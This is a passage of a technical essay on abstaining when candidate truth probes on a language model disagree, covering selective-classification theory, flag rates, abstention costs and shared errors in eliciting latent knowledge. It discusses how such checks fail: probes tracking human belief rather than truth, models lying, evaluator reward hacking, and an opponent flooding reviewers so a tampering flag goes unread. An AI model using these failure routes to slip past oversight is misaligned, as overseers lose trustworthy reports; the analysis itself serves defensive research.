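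The model that stores $d$ unrelated facts is a more extreme case. If the search admits every logically consistent direction, each of the $2^d$ lists of plus and minus ones is a candidate. The correct list is among them, so the guarantee holds. But a label on one fact carries no information about the others. Any given unlabelled fact is true in half of the lists that fit the labels and false in the other half, so the rule answers only the questions that people have already answered.

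El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that for linear classifiers, which form an infinite class, no coverage guarantee can hold for every distribution of questions. They place the questions on two arcs in a plane that bulge towards each other, like the facing sides of two separate circles. The target is a straight line between the arcs, so everything on one arc is true and everything on the other is false. Because the arcs curve outwards, for any unlabelled point there is a line that cuts off that one point and leaves all the labelled points on their correct sides. The rule therefore abstains on every unlabelled point, however many labels there are, and coverage is zero. An ordinary learner does well on the same data, because with enough labels almost any line that fits them is right about almost all the points.

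The arcs are contrived, but linear probes on a language model have the same problem. To apply the rule to linear classifiers, we add the new question to the labelled ones as "true" and check whether a plane can still separate the two classes, then repeat the check with the question marked "false". If a plane can separate the classes both times, the rule abstains. In $n$ dimensions, a plane can separate any $n + 1$ points in every possible way unless the points lie in a special arrangement. Llama-2-7b's activations are lists of 4,096 numbers, so with up to 4,096 trusted labels, both checks practically always succeed and the rule abstains on practically every new question. Trusted labels alone therefore cannot narrow down the probes enough, and the rule needs a search that returns only a few candidates to begin with.

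A positive result holds for linear classifiers when the questions come from a finite number of bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters. But its bound contains $\log m$ raised to the power of the number of dimensions, so the result isn't useful in spaces with thousands of dimensions.

One number describes how well a set of hypotheses suits the rule. Steve Hanneke's disagreement coefficient compares how much the hypotheses near the target disagree as a group with how far each of them is from the target. In the definition that Hashimoto, Yadlowsky and Duchi (2018), in *Derivative free optimization via repeated classification*, use, $B(f^*, r)$ contains the hypotheses that differ from the target on at most a share $r$ of questions, and the coefficient is

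$$\theta = \sup_{r > 0} \frac{P\big(\mathrm{DIS}(B(f^*, r))\big)}{r}$$

For cut-offs on evenly spread scores, the hypotheses within $r$ of the target disagree on a stretch of width $2r$, so $\theta = 2$. If every hypothesis in the version space errs on less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, the rule abstains on at most $\theta\varepsilon$ of them. With $k$ candidates, $\theta$ is at most $k - 1$, because each candidate other than the target adds at most $r$ to the region. So if each of eight candidates errs on less than 2% of questions, the system flags at most 7 × 2% = 14%. The 2% is the error rate on questions the system faces in use, not on the trusted ones.

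Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017) prove in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* that abstention falls quickly with more labels exactly when the disagreement coefficient stays small. A learner can then also avoid most of the labelling by requesting labels only for questions on which the hypotheses disagree.

### Learning from flags

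Flagged questions are the ones most worth labelling. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) developed a theory based on this idea in *Knows What It Knows*. An opponent picks a target hypothesis from a set $H$ and presents questions one at a time, in any order. The learner must either answer each question correctly or output "I don't know", in which case it receives the true answer. A single wrong answer counts as failure, and the number of "I don't know" outputs must stay below a fixed limit.

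For a finite $H$ and labels without errors, their enumeration algorithm does this:

1. Keep all hypotheses that fit the true answers received so far.
2. If they agree on the new question, give their answer.
3. If they disagree, output "I don't know", receive the true answer, and delete every hypothesis that gave a different one.

Each "I don't know" removes at least one hypothesis, because the remaining hypotheses gave at least two different answers and only one was right. The target is never removed, so the algorithm can output "I don't know" at most $|H| - 1$ times.

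Li and colleagues give the example of a bar whose patrons include one troublemaker and one peacemaker. A fight breaks out whenever the troublemaker is there without the peacemaker. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible groups, and a learner that only memorises outcomes might have to output "I don't know" once for each. The enumeration algorithm outputs "I don't know" at most 89 times, because there are only 90 ways to assign the two roles.

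With eight surviving candidates, the top of Burns's range of 1 to 3 bits, the system raises at most seven flags. It reaches that limit if, at each flag, only one candidate disagrees with the rest and that candidate is wrong. If the candidates split evenly every time, three flags reduce eight candidates to four, two and then one. If a candidate that disagrees with all the others is right, a single flag eliminates the rest. The limit doesn't depend on how many questions the system faces or how odd they are. Even 1,024 candidates cause at most 1,023 flags over a billion questions. With eight candidates, then, at most seven true answers, on questions where the candidates disagree, would identify the truth feature, which is the task that Burns hoped to solve without labels.

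The limit of seven applies only if a person or another process can find out the true answer to each flagged question. A flag shows that at least one candidate is wrong, but not which one. If the system refuses to answer and nobody finds the true answer, the system cannot delete any candidate, and it will flag the same question if asked again. A system whose candidates disagree on 5% of questions would then flag about 500 of every 10,000 questions indefinitely.

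How hard it is to get correct labels for the flagged questions depends on what the system is meant to predict. *Reliable prediction*, an article on AI alignment, discusses this kind of learning for a system that predicts how people would answer questions. The system withholds predictions that are likely to be unreliable and gathers training data instead. A person's answer is by definition the correct label for that system, but when truth features are used, people may be wrong on exactly the questions that are flagged.

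The assumption that some candidate gets every question right may also be unrealistic. Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) drop it in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* and let each hypothesis abstain too. They compare the learner with the hypothesis that makes no mistakes and abstains least. This fits truth features quite well, since a good one should be near 0.5 where the model has no information. The learner may then never stop abstaining, because even the best hypothesis abstains on some questions.

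As before, the learner receives the true answer only after abstaining. When the remaining hypotheses disagree, it abstains with a fixed probability to obtain a label, and otherwise picks one of their answers. Over $T$ questions, it can limit mistakes to roughly $T^{\mu}$ and abstentions beyond those of the best hypothesis to roughly $T^{1-\mu}$, for any $\mu$ between 0 and 1. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no learner can achieve a better tradeoff. For 10,000 questions, $\mu = 1/2$ gives on the order of 100 mistakes and 100 extra abstentions, ignoring constant factors. A system that must never accept a wrong answer needs $\mu$ near 0, and its extra abstentions can then grow almost in proportion to the number of questions.

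### Questions chosen by an opponent

The planner in the vault example searches through many plans and may choose one unlike anything in the training data. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) study a learner that faces ordinary questions, drawn at random from a fixed distribution, mixed with questions that an opponent inserts at will. The learner cannot tell which is which. Any wrong answer counts against it, but abstaining counts against it only on ordinary questions. The target hypothesis gives the true answer to every question, including the inserted ones, and the learner sees that answer afterwards.

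By the proof above, the unanimity rule makes no errors when the truth is among the candidates, but it may abstain on too many ordinary questions. For cut-offs on a score, it abstains on at most $2 \ln T$ of them, or about 18 when $T$ is 10,000. For other classes, the result depends on the star number. This is the largest $s$ for which there are $s$ questions and a central hypothesis such that, for each question, some other hypothesis in the class differs from the central one on that question and agrees with it on the rest. If the star number is finite, abstentions grow no faster than $s \log T$. If it is infinite, any error-free rule's abstentions grow in proportion to $T$ in the worst case. Cut-offs have a star number of 2, and a class of eight candidates has a star number of at most 7, but hypotheses of the form "true if the score lies between $a$ and $b$" have an infinite one.

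Goel and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing a few errors. Their main theorem uses the VC dimension $d$, which is the largest number of questions for which every possible combination of answers is given by some hypothesis. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary questions, it can keep the expected number of errors below $d^2 \log T$ and the expected number of abstentions on ordinary questions below $6d$, however many questions the opponent inserts.

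For each new question, the algorithm splits the version space into the hypotheses that answer "yes" and those that answer "no". It measures how varied each group is by the chance that, on $k$ random ordinary questions, every combination of answers is given by some hypothesis in the group. Here $k$ starts at $d$ and falls as the version space shrinks. If both groups keep at least 60% of the current variety, the algorithm abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer of the more varied group. If this answer is wrong, the variety drops by at least 40%, which can happen only a limited number of times. Ordinary questions rarely leave both groups with 60% of the variety, so the algorithm rarely abstains on them.

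The theorem still holds if the learner never sees the true answers to the questions on which it abstains. This is compatible with the point about endless flags because this algorithm learns from the questions it does answer, including those it gets wrong. Somebody has to notice and report those errors, but nobody would do so in the vault.

For a few truth features, the unanimity rule works better. Eight candidates have a VC dimension of at most 3, so the theorem allows about 80 errors in 10,000 questions. The unanimity rule makes no errors and flags at most seven questions, including inserted ones. For all linear probes on 4,096 activations, the VC dimension $d$ is 4,097, and the theorem's limit on errors is far larger than the number of questions. The theorem is useful for infinite classes with a small VC dimension, but nobody has shown that truth features form such a class.

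### Whether truth probes meet the premises

Applied to truth probes, the guarantee is an argument with three premises:

1. One of the candidates gives the true answer to every question.
2. Every label used to eliminate candidates was correct.
3. The system compares all the candidates that survived elimination.

If all three hold, any answer on which the candidates agree is true.

Taken literally, the first premise is false, since even good probes make mistakes. But agreement still gives a weaker guarantee if one of the candidates is mostly accurate. Let $e$ be the error rate of the best surviving candidate and $\Phi$ the coverage, the fraction of questions the system answers. Whenever the system answers, it gives the same answer as the best candidate, so it can be wrong only where that candidate is wrong. Selective risk, the error rate among answered questions, is therefore at most $e/\Phi$.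 If the best candidate errs on 5% of questions and the system answers 80%, selective risk is at most 6.25%. At the same coverage, the average accuracy of 71.2% that Burns and colleagues reported for CCS gives a limit of 36%, which is a very weak guarantee.

This limit is at least as high as the best candidate's error rate. Abstaining improves on the best candidate only if its errors tend to fall on questions where another candidate disagrees. The theory doesn't determine how often all candidates share an error, so this has to be measured. A probe can recover at most what the model's information supports, so where the model is misinformed, a unanimous answer may match that information perfectly and still be false.

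The second premise is fragile, because a single wrong label eliminates the truth. If 1% of labels are wrong at random, a feature that is always right has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 labels. Li and colleagues point out that if no hypothesis fits all the answers, the target was not in the set. With unreliable labels, it could also mean that a label was wrong. But this failure may never appear if the candidates include a human-belief feature, because that feature fits common mistakes in the labels.

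One remedy is to keep every candidate whose error rate is close to the lowest, as in a Rashomon set. Rivest and Sloan note that their procedure can tolerate a small amount of noise, but with a weaker guarantee. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv describe a version with a margin wide enough that the best candidate is almost certainly kept. If the remaining candidates all agree, their answer then matches the best candidate's with high probability.

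Such a margin requires many labels. For 95% confidence across eight candidates at once, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 34 percentage points with 100 labels and 3.4 with 10,000. With 100 labels, the system would hardly ever eliminate a candidate. And if the labelling errors follow what people believe, the human-belief feature may still score best.

Labels that come from flags are the most exposed to this problem. Suppose that, on the night the camera is tampered with, the owner checks the screen in response to the flag and replies that the diamond is there. The enumeration algorithm then deletes the model-belief feature, leaving only the human-belief feature. No question raises a flag again, and the system reports whatever the camera shows. It would have been better if the owner had not replied. An answer to a flagged question should eliminate candidates only if it rests on evidence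 that the tampering could not have affected, such as what the owner sees after opening the vault.

The third premise is stronger than the proof requires, which is only that the target be in the set. A system that overlooks a false candidate therefore makes no additional errors and may even answer more questions. But nobody knows which candidate is true, so the only way to be sure of including it is to include them all. Rivest and Sloan could do this because each part of their definitions combines two earlier items with "and" or "or", which leaves a manageable list of formulas, but there is no such list of the directions in an activation space.

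For linear classifiers, Hashimoto and colleagues offer a substitute that refits the classifier many times, each time with different random weights on the training examples, and answers only if all the refits agree. About 60 refits are enough for 95% confidence. But refits cluster near the middle of the version space, while a rare classifier that disagrees with them may be at its edge. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore push each refit away from the original by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. This makes their limit on abstention grow in proportion to the number of dimensions.

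Their proof requires a strongly convex loss, which has a single best solution. The CCS loss has at least two, a probe and its reverse. Running CCS from 30 random starts and comparing the results is much like their method, but it lacks the outward push and the proof. The runs may all settle on a more prominent feature, such as pleasantness on COPA. If they do, the candidates don't include the truth feature, so the guarantee doesn't apply, and the only visible effect may be that the system raises fewer flags.

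## How often flags would fire and what abstaining costs

Few flags can mean that the candidates are good or that the truth feature is missing, so designers need a rough estimate of how many to expect. With two candidates and yes-or-no verdicts, the number depends only on how often each candidate is wrong and how often both are wrong.

### Two candidates

Suppose the first candidate is wrong on a share $e_1$ of questions, the second on $e_2$, and both on $c$. A yes-no question has only one wrong answer, so the candidates agree when both are wrong as well as when both are right. They disagree when exactly one is wrong. The first is wrong alone on $e_1 - c$ of questions and the second on $e_2 - c$, which gives

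$$\text{flag rate} = e_1 + e_2 - 2c$$

If two candidates have error rates of 5% and 20%, and both are wrong on 3% of questions, then the first alone is wrong on 2% and the second alone on 17%. The system flags the 19% of questions on which they disagree and answers the other 81%, including the 3% on which both are wrong.

The overlap $c$ makes the flag rate a poor measure of quality. With the same two error rates, the flag rate could be anywhere from 15% to 25%. It is 25% if the candidates never err on the same question, so every answer the system gives is correct. It is 15% if the better candidate errs only on questions the other also gets wrong, so the system accepts all of the better candidate's mistakes. Comparing the two systems by coverage alone would favor the second, because it flags fewer questions.

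Counting flags requires no labels, and the flag rate sets a minimum for the candidates' combined error. Since $c$ cannot be negative, the two error rates must add up to at least the flag rate. If two candidates disagree on 19% of questions, at least one of them is wrong on 9.5% or more. A low flag rate does not show that the candidates are accurate, because they can agree on wrong answers.

### When one candidate tracks human belief

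If the first candidate always gives the true answer, $e_1$ and $c$ are both zero and the flag rate is $e_2$. So if the other candidate is the human-belief feature, the system flags exactly the questions that people get wrong. The table applies this to 10,000 questions with made-up rates of human error.

| Kind of question | Number | People are wrong on | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,000 | 1% | 90 |
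| Specialist | 900 | 15% | 135 |
| Beyond what people know | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| All | 10,000 | 2.75% | 275 |

The system answers more than 97% of questions overall, but it abstains on half of those in the third row, where people can only guess and the model knows the answer. A range rule would flag nearly all of these questions. A trial run on routine questions would not reveal this problem, since only 1% of those are flagged.

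The rule's most serious drawback is probably that once the human-belief feature is among the remaining candidates, the system can never return an answer that contradicts what people believe. On the 50 questions in the third row that the system does answer, the human-belief feature happened to favor the correct answer.

The system can still check human opinion. In the example, people are wrong on 275 of 10,000 questions, and the system flags exactly those. This is very useful to a hospital or a court that would otherwise have acted on all 10,000 beliefs, but much less useful to a scientist who wants to know whether an untested drug will work.

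If the truth feature is imperfect, some flags come from the model's mistakes instead of people's. Suppose that on specialist questions the model is wrong 5% of the time, people are wrong 15% of the time, and both are wrong 3% of the time. The system would flag 14% of these questions, and people would be right on one in seven of those.

### More than two candidates

The system answers when all candidates are right or all are wrong, and flags every other question. Adding a candidate can't make unanimity more common, so it never lowers the flag rate. How quickly the rate rises depends on how the errors are distributed across questions. The table compares two cases in which every candidate is wrong on 5% of questions. In the first, the candidates' errors are independent. In the second, 10% of the questions are hard, each candidate independently has a 50% chance of being wrong on those, and every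 candidate is right on the rest.

| Number of candidates | 2 | 3 | 8 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 9.5% | 14% | 34% | 64% |
| Errors only on hard questions | 5% | 7.5% | 9.9% | 10% |

If candidates err independently, eight of them are enough to make the system abstain on a third of all questions. If they err only on hard questions, the flag rate levels off at the share of hard questions as more candidates are added.

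*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured something similar for models' ordinary answers. It gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four variants, and a model passes a family only if it gets all four variants right on repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed 80.5% to 92.4% of families, with an average of 85.8%.

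The same five models scored 100% on a lenient measure that counts a family as a success if any attempt is right, so every family with a wrong answer also had a right one. A system that flagged mixed results would have flagged about 14% of families, although only 2% to 4% of individual answers were wrong. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

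The errors also seem to fall mostly in certain families, as in the second row of the table. Even two attempts at each variant give eight answers. If each independently had a 97% chance of being right, all eight would be right only 78% of the time, and the five models did better than that.

The exam is only an analogue, because it compares one model's repeated answers to slightly different questions, whereas an abstaining system compares different internal features on the same question. A probe also lacks the randomness of text generation, since the same activations always give the same output. The exam's rates are also likely to be too high for typical questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Still, in both settings, requiring several answers to be right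 at once can turn a small error rate into a much larger rate of disagreement, even on questions that are easy for people.

The size of the difference varies between models. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning in data analysis, ran three models ten times each on 45 tasks. Over five attempts, GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B were far less likely to succeed every time than to succeed at least once. GPT-6 Astra's chance of succeeding every time hardly changed with the number of attempts, which means that it either solves a task nearly every time or fails it nearly every time. Comparing attempts from such a model would raise few flags and miss most of the failures.

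### A few candidates or exponentially many

Burns expected two to eight candidates to remain after the search, but there could be vastly more, judging by an objection to a different proposal. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways of eliciting latent knowledge. Some entrants proposed training many reporters and keeping those that agree with the rest. The Center replied that this can help only if direct translators are already among the reporters, and that obtaining even one would be most of the solution.

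In the discussion of the results, one contestant proposed looking for the outliers instead. If training produces human simulators more often than direct translators, the simulators should form a large group on unfamiliar inputs and the translators a small one. The reply was that the simulators would not form one group, because there are exponentially many ways to modify a human simulator so that it behaves differently outside the training data. Training may be more likely to produce each of these modified versions than the direct translator.

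Suppose 20 kinds of situation never occur in training, and in each one a reporter can answer either as a person would or the opposite way. This makes $2^{20}$ possible reporters, over a million, which all fit every label and agree on everything outside those situations. If each situation accounts for 0.5% of questions, the system flags at most 10% of questions. The flag rate is set by the share of questions on which some candidate deviates, so adding candidates that deviate only on those same questions doesn't raise it. One true answer from each kind of situation would be enough to reduce the million reporters to one.

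The objection is more damaging for the questions inside those situations. The system flags every one of them, whatever information the model has, so a flag no longer means that people are wrong. It flags questions about a harmless new type of camera as well as questions about a tampered one. And if reporters can deviate on single questions, even true answers to flagged questions don't help with later ones, as with the model that stores unrelated facts.

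The Alignment Research Center's post describes another kind of human simulator that would add many flags. This reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. It picks one of the situations that a person would consider possible given the footage, and answers as if that were the real one. When such reporters disagree, the flag shows only that people are unsure. If people would put the chance that the diamond is still there at 80%, two of these reporters with independent random numbers would disagree 32% of the time, and at least two in a group of 20 would almost always disagree.

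Some other candidates would add no flags. The post also considers a sequence of increasingly careful human judges, and a model might represent the conclusions of several of them. Suppose a layperson is wrong on 20% of questions, a specialist on 8% and a panel with plenty of time on 3%, and that the less careful judges also get wrong every question that a more careful judge gets wrong. With the truth feature as a fourth candidate, the flag rate is 20%, the same as with only the layperson and the truth feature. Removing the layperson would reduce it to 8%, so in this case it helps to identify the weakest candidate and find a legitimate reason to discard it.

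The exponential objection concerns trained reporters, which can take any form that fits the labels. It is weaker against Burns's estimate, which counts only features that the model computes for its own predictions. Computing a million distorted versions of human opinion would do little to improve those predictions.

Studies of probes give Burns's low estimate some support. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes from a model's early layers point in different directions and mostly detect whether a sentence contains a negation. In later layers, the probes become much more alike on factual questions, but they converge less on arithmetic and multi-step reasoning. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that a truth direction for affirmative statements and a more general one are more consistent in more capable models. These results suggest that searching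 only the late layers of a strong model would return fewer distinct candidates, at least for simple facts.

*From Directions to Cones* (2025) looks for truth in a cone of directions, made up of a few basic directions at right angles to each other and every mixture of them with no negative weights. Two or more basic directions give infinitely many candidates. If these all give the same answers, they count as one candidate for the flag rate, and the paper treats them as expressions of one concept.

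None of these findings separates the truth feature from the human-belief feature, because truth probes are usually trained on simple facts with known answers. The convergence makes it less likely that there are many candidates, but we can't tell from it whether there are one or two.

### What a missing answer costs

Whether a flag rate of 19% is acceptable depends on what errors and missing answers cost. A system should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of giving no answer, a rule that *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025) credits to Chow. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, put this in a convenient form. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $L$ points, and refusing a question that has an answer loses $C_R$ points. If the answer has probability $p$ of being correct, answering is worth $p - (1-p)L$ on average and refusing is worth $-C_R$.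 The system should therefore answer when

$$p \ge \frac{L - C_R}{1 + L}$$

Lei and colleagues contrast a slip in a practice algebra problem, which does little harm, with a wrong dose of medication. They mostly use a penalty of 2 points for refusing to answer. With that penalty, if they deduct 3 points for a wrong algebra answer and 50 for a wrong dose, the system should answer when it is at least 25% likely to be right in algebra and at least 94% likely for a dose.

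The probabilities come from the two candidates with error rates of 5% and 20%. When they agree, they are right on 78 of 81 questions, or 96%. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If nothing indicates which candidate is better, a system can only pick one at random, which gives it a 50% chance of being right. The table shows the expected score per 100 questions for three policies. It includes a more dangerous drug, for which a wrong dose loses 100 points.

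| Cost of a wrong answer | Always answer | Abstain on flags | Never answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (algebra) | 50 | 31 | −200 |
| 50 (medication) | −538 | −110 | −200 |
| 100 (dangerous drug) | −1,163 | −260 | −200 |

For algebra, the system should ignore the flags and guess, because a mistake is hardly worse than a refusal. For ordinary medication, abstaining when a flag fires is by far the best of the three policies. For the dangerous drug, the system shouldn't answer at all, because the required probability is 97% and agreement between these candidates provides less than that. Abstaining on disagreement is the right policy for a middle range of stakes, and that range depends on how reliable agreement is.

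Knowing which candidate has the 5% error rate, and answering every question from it, would raise the algebra score from 50 to 80. For ordinary medication, the same policy would score −155, which is still worse than abstaining when the candidates disagree. The better candidate is right on 17 of the 19 flagged questions, or 89%, and answering the dose question requires 94%. So at high stakes the disagreement is useful even to someone who has identified the better candidate.

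The penalty for refusing also varies. If a patient needs a dose immediately and nobody else can supply one, a refusal might lose 30 points instead of 2. Answering a question about ordinary medication then requires only a 39% probability of being correct, and answering at random becomes better than refusing.

If it is hard to assign points to mistakes and abstentions, the designer can choose the required probability directly. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) does this for short factual questions with a threshold $\tau$. A correct answer earns $1 - \tau$, a wrong one loses $\tau$ and an abstention scores zero, so answering has a positive expected score exactly when the probability of being right is above $\tau$. At a threshold of 0.85, one mistake cancels the gain from between five and six correct answers. With the two candidates above, the model would earn 0.11 points on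 average per agreed answer and lose 0.35 on average per guess on a flagged question.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested a possibly simpler approach, in which the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer and the language model decides when to abstain. The models kept giving wrong answers even when the penalty was far larger than the reward.

More capable models aren't reliably better at abstaining. Lei and colleagues mixed answerable questions with questions that a model should refuse, for example because they rest on a false premise. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for the older GPT-5, but it refused only 62% of the questions it should have refused, compared with 80% for GPT-5. Letting a model reason before answering had a similar effect. Reasoning raised MiMo V2.5's correct answers from 60% to 74% of the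 answerable questions, but lowered its correct refusals from 82% to 58%. These results favour a rule outside the model, in which the designer decides how to weigh wrong answers against abstentions and the model's own willingness to answer plays no part.

### Reviewers and the base rate of real problems

If people review the flags, the right penalty for abstaining depends on how busy they are. Lei and colleagues treat every unnecessary refusal as using one unit of a shared budget for follow-up requests. They prove that limiting this budget is equivalent to applying a fixed penalty to each refusal. Economists call this penalty a shadow price, the value of one more unit of the budget. Another flag always takes reviewers time to check, but when they are fully occupied, it also leaves some other question unchecked, so the penalty rises and the system should abstain less often.

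Suppose a system receives 10,000 questions a day and each flag takes ten minutes to review. The 275 flags from the earlier example would require about six full-time reviewers. A flag rate of 19% would require 40. Eight candidates, each wrong 5% of the time independently of the others, would require about 70, and at that point many organisations would presumably switch the flags off.

Most of these flags will have nothing to do with the problem that worries people most. Let $\pi$ be the share of questions on which someone has tampered with the evidence, $s$ the chance that tampering raises a flag, and $f$ the flag rate on all other questions. The share of flags that involve tampering is

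$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

If one question in 10,000 involves tampering, tampering always raises a flag, and 2.75% of the other questions are also flagged, then about one flag in 276 is a case of tampering. Reviewers with time for 50 randomly chosen flags a day would have an 18% chance of seeing it. They would also have to recognise it after weeks of flags with ordinary explanations, which would be hard.

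The best way to improve these odds is to lower $f$. A separate flag for confident contradictions would leave out the many questions on which people are unsure. If it brought the flag rate on other questions down to 0.2%, one flag in 21 would involve tampering, and the reviewers could check every flag on most days. This assumes that tampering produces confident contradictions, as it does in the vault example.

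If one candidate really does track the truth, the other 275 flags still mark questions that people get wrong, and correcting each mistake may or may not be worth ten minutes. Reviewers can start with the flags where an error would do the most harm, so that a disputed dose comes before a disputed algebra answer. This ordering protects against accidents better than against an opponent, because someone who wants a particular flag to go unread can submit a few hundred questions about common medical misconceptions on the same day. Each will raise a genuine flag with high stakes.

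## When all candidates agree on a wrong answer

Reviewers see only flagged questions. A shared error occurs when all surviving candidates give the same wrong answer, so the system returns that answer without flagging the question. When the system compares yes-or-no verdicts, every wrong answer it returns is a shared error, so the value of agreement depends on how common shared errors are.

### How much error agreement leaves

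In the earlier example, two candidates with error rates of 5% and 20% are both wrong on 3% of questions. The system answers 81% of questions, so its selective risk is 3/81, or 3.7%. Abstaining on the other 19% lowers the error rate from the better candidate's 5% to 3.7%, a small reduction for that many abstentions. If the candidates erred independently, both would be wrong on only 1% of questions and the system would answer 77%, so selective risk would be 1/77, or 1.3%.

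The rule does harm once both candidates are wrong on more than 4.2% of questions, because the accepted answers are then wrong more often than the better candidate's answers to all questions. When this overlap reaches its maximum of 5%, selective risk is 5.9%, because every flag removes a question that the better candidate answered correctly.

Adding candidates reduces shared error quickly if their errors are independent and slowly if they are not. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, derives a formula for panels of language models that can be applied to probes too. It assumes that each question has its own difficulty, drawn from a beta distribution, and that models err independently once the difficulty is fixed. On yes-no questions, the chance that all $M$ candidates are wrong is then

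$$\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{ek+j}{k+j}, \qquad k=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

where $e$ is each candidate's error rate and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two candidates. The table shows the result for candidates that are each wrong on 5% of questions.

| Correlation between errors | 2 candidates | 3 candidates | 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.02% |
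| 0.5 | 2.6% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 0.8 | 4.1% | 3.6% | 2.8% |

Counting disagreements isn't enough to tell which row applies. Suppose three candidates are each wrong on 10% of questions, and each pair is wrong together on 3%. If every pair shares the same 3%, all three are wrong together on 3% of questions. If each pair has a separate 3%, the three are never all wrong at once. Either way, each pair disagrees on 14% of questions and the system flags 21%, but selective risk is 3.8% in the first case and zero in the second.

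*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a general version of this for language model judges, which score other models' answers. If an answer's true quality were higher by some amount and every judge's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would be the same. So neither the scores nor any measure of disagreement computed from them can reveal an error that all the judges share. Detecting it requires an outside measure of quality, such as trusted labels.

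### A prominent feature that isn't truth

Shared errors are most damaging when the truth feature is not among the candidates. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that the CCS loss does not protect against this. For any yes-no property of questions, such as having an even number of words, a probe can output 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. A probe that answers every question by counting its words can therefore achieve the lowest possible CCS loss.

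A second theorem starts from any probe and any property, and constructs a new probe by replacing each probability $p$ with $1-p$ wherever the original probe's answer differs from the property. The new probe's answers match the property everywhere, and its loss equals the original's. The proof uses a corrected loss that treats high and low probabilities alike. Neither theorem shows that a linear probe could compute the property or that training would find it. That depends on which features are prominent in the activations, which the paper's experiments test.

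The experiments used three methods that need no labels: CCS, the direction of greatest variation, and a method that sorts the activations into two clusters. In one experiment, the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts that asked whether a film review was positive. On the model Chinchilla, accuracy fell to chance, 50%. The direction of greatest variation and the clusters separated "Banana" from "Shed", and so did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly. Candidates drawn from these probes would agree on nearly every review and be right half the time.

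A few trusted labels would expose this failure. A feature unrelated to the truth matches all ten of ten labels only about once in 500 times, even when its sign is chosen to fit them. A feature that is right on all the labelled questions but wrong elsewhere is a bigger problem. In another experiment, a character called Alice sorted texts by topic. The prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because Alice dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but were still accurate on other topics. Trusted labels that cover only those other topics would not expose such a probe.

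Abstaining on disagreement would have worked fairly well here. The probes differed only in their random starting points. The rest gave the true topic for companies, and the two other methods mostly did too. If each CCS run has an even chance of ending up with Alice's opinion, all five runs will do so about 3% of the time.

Abstaining on disagreement works less well when one feature is so prominent that every method finds it instead of truth. Canavan and colleagues tested methods for finding factual correctness on statements that a fact-checking website had rated, each also labelled for political leaning. Every method they tried matched political leaning better than factual correctness, except a group of ensembles that combined many directions of variation. Even a probe trained with correct labels on simple number comparisons failed this way, so a few easy labels did not help. Canavan and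 colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because in real use there may be no correct answers to compare with.

The model may also have no feature for the quantity people want to measure. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes a test in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this preference, and the paper's method did no better than guessing. A model can surely represent the truth of ordinary facts more easily than a private taste in poems. But for a question such as whether a plan is "safe", it may well have several related concepts and none that matches what people mean.

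### Probes with the same blind spot

Even if the model represents truth, all the probes can miss it because they often share a layer, a prompt template and a set of contrast pairs. A flaw in any of these affects every probe that shares it. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, the three methods were more accurate on questions about common misconceptions when the prompt asked for literal answers. Two probes that both use the worse template may agree only because they share it. Using several templates is an easy precaution.

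If researchers collect training data only in situations where the model tells the truth, the correct answer always matches the model's output, and a probe could learn to track either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines this in a game where models sometimes lie. Probes fitted only on truthful play still tracked the correct answer in the middle layers when the model lied, but their readings were reversed in later layers. Late-layer probes would therefore agree on the lie, but adding middle-layer probes would reveal a disagreement.

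von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight linear probes from earlier work on truth, lies and deception. They built three datasets in which truth runs against something that usually goes along with it:

- Obedience: the model must put its answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)" and a wrong one as "[11]".
- Likelihood: earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, so the model is more likely to produce a false one.
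- A character's belief: the prompt gives the model the role of someone who privately believes, for example, that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling it to express that belief.

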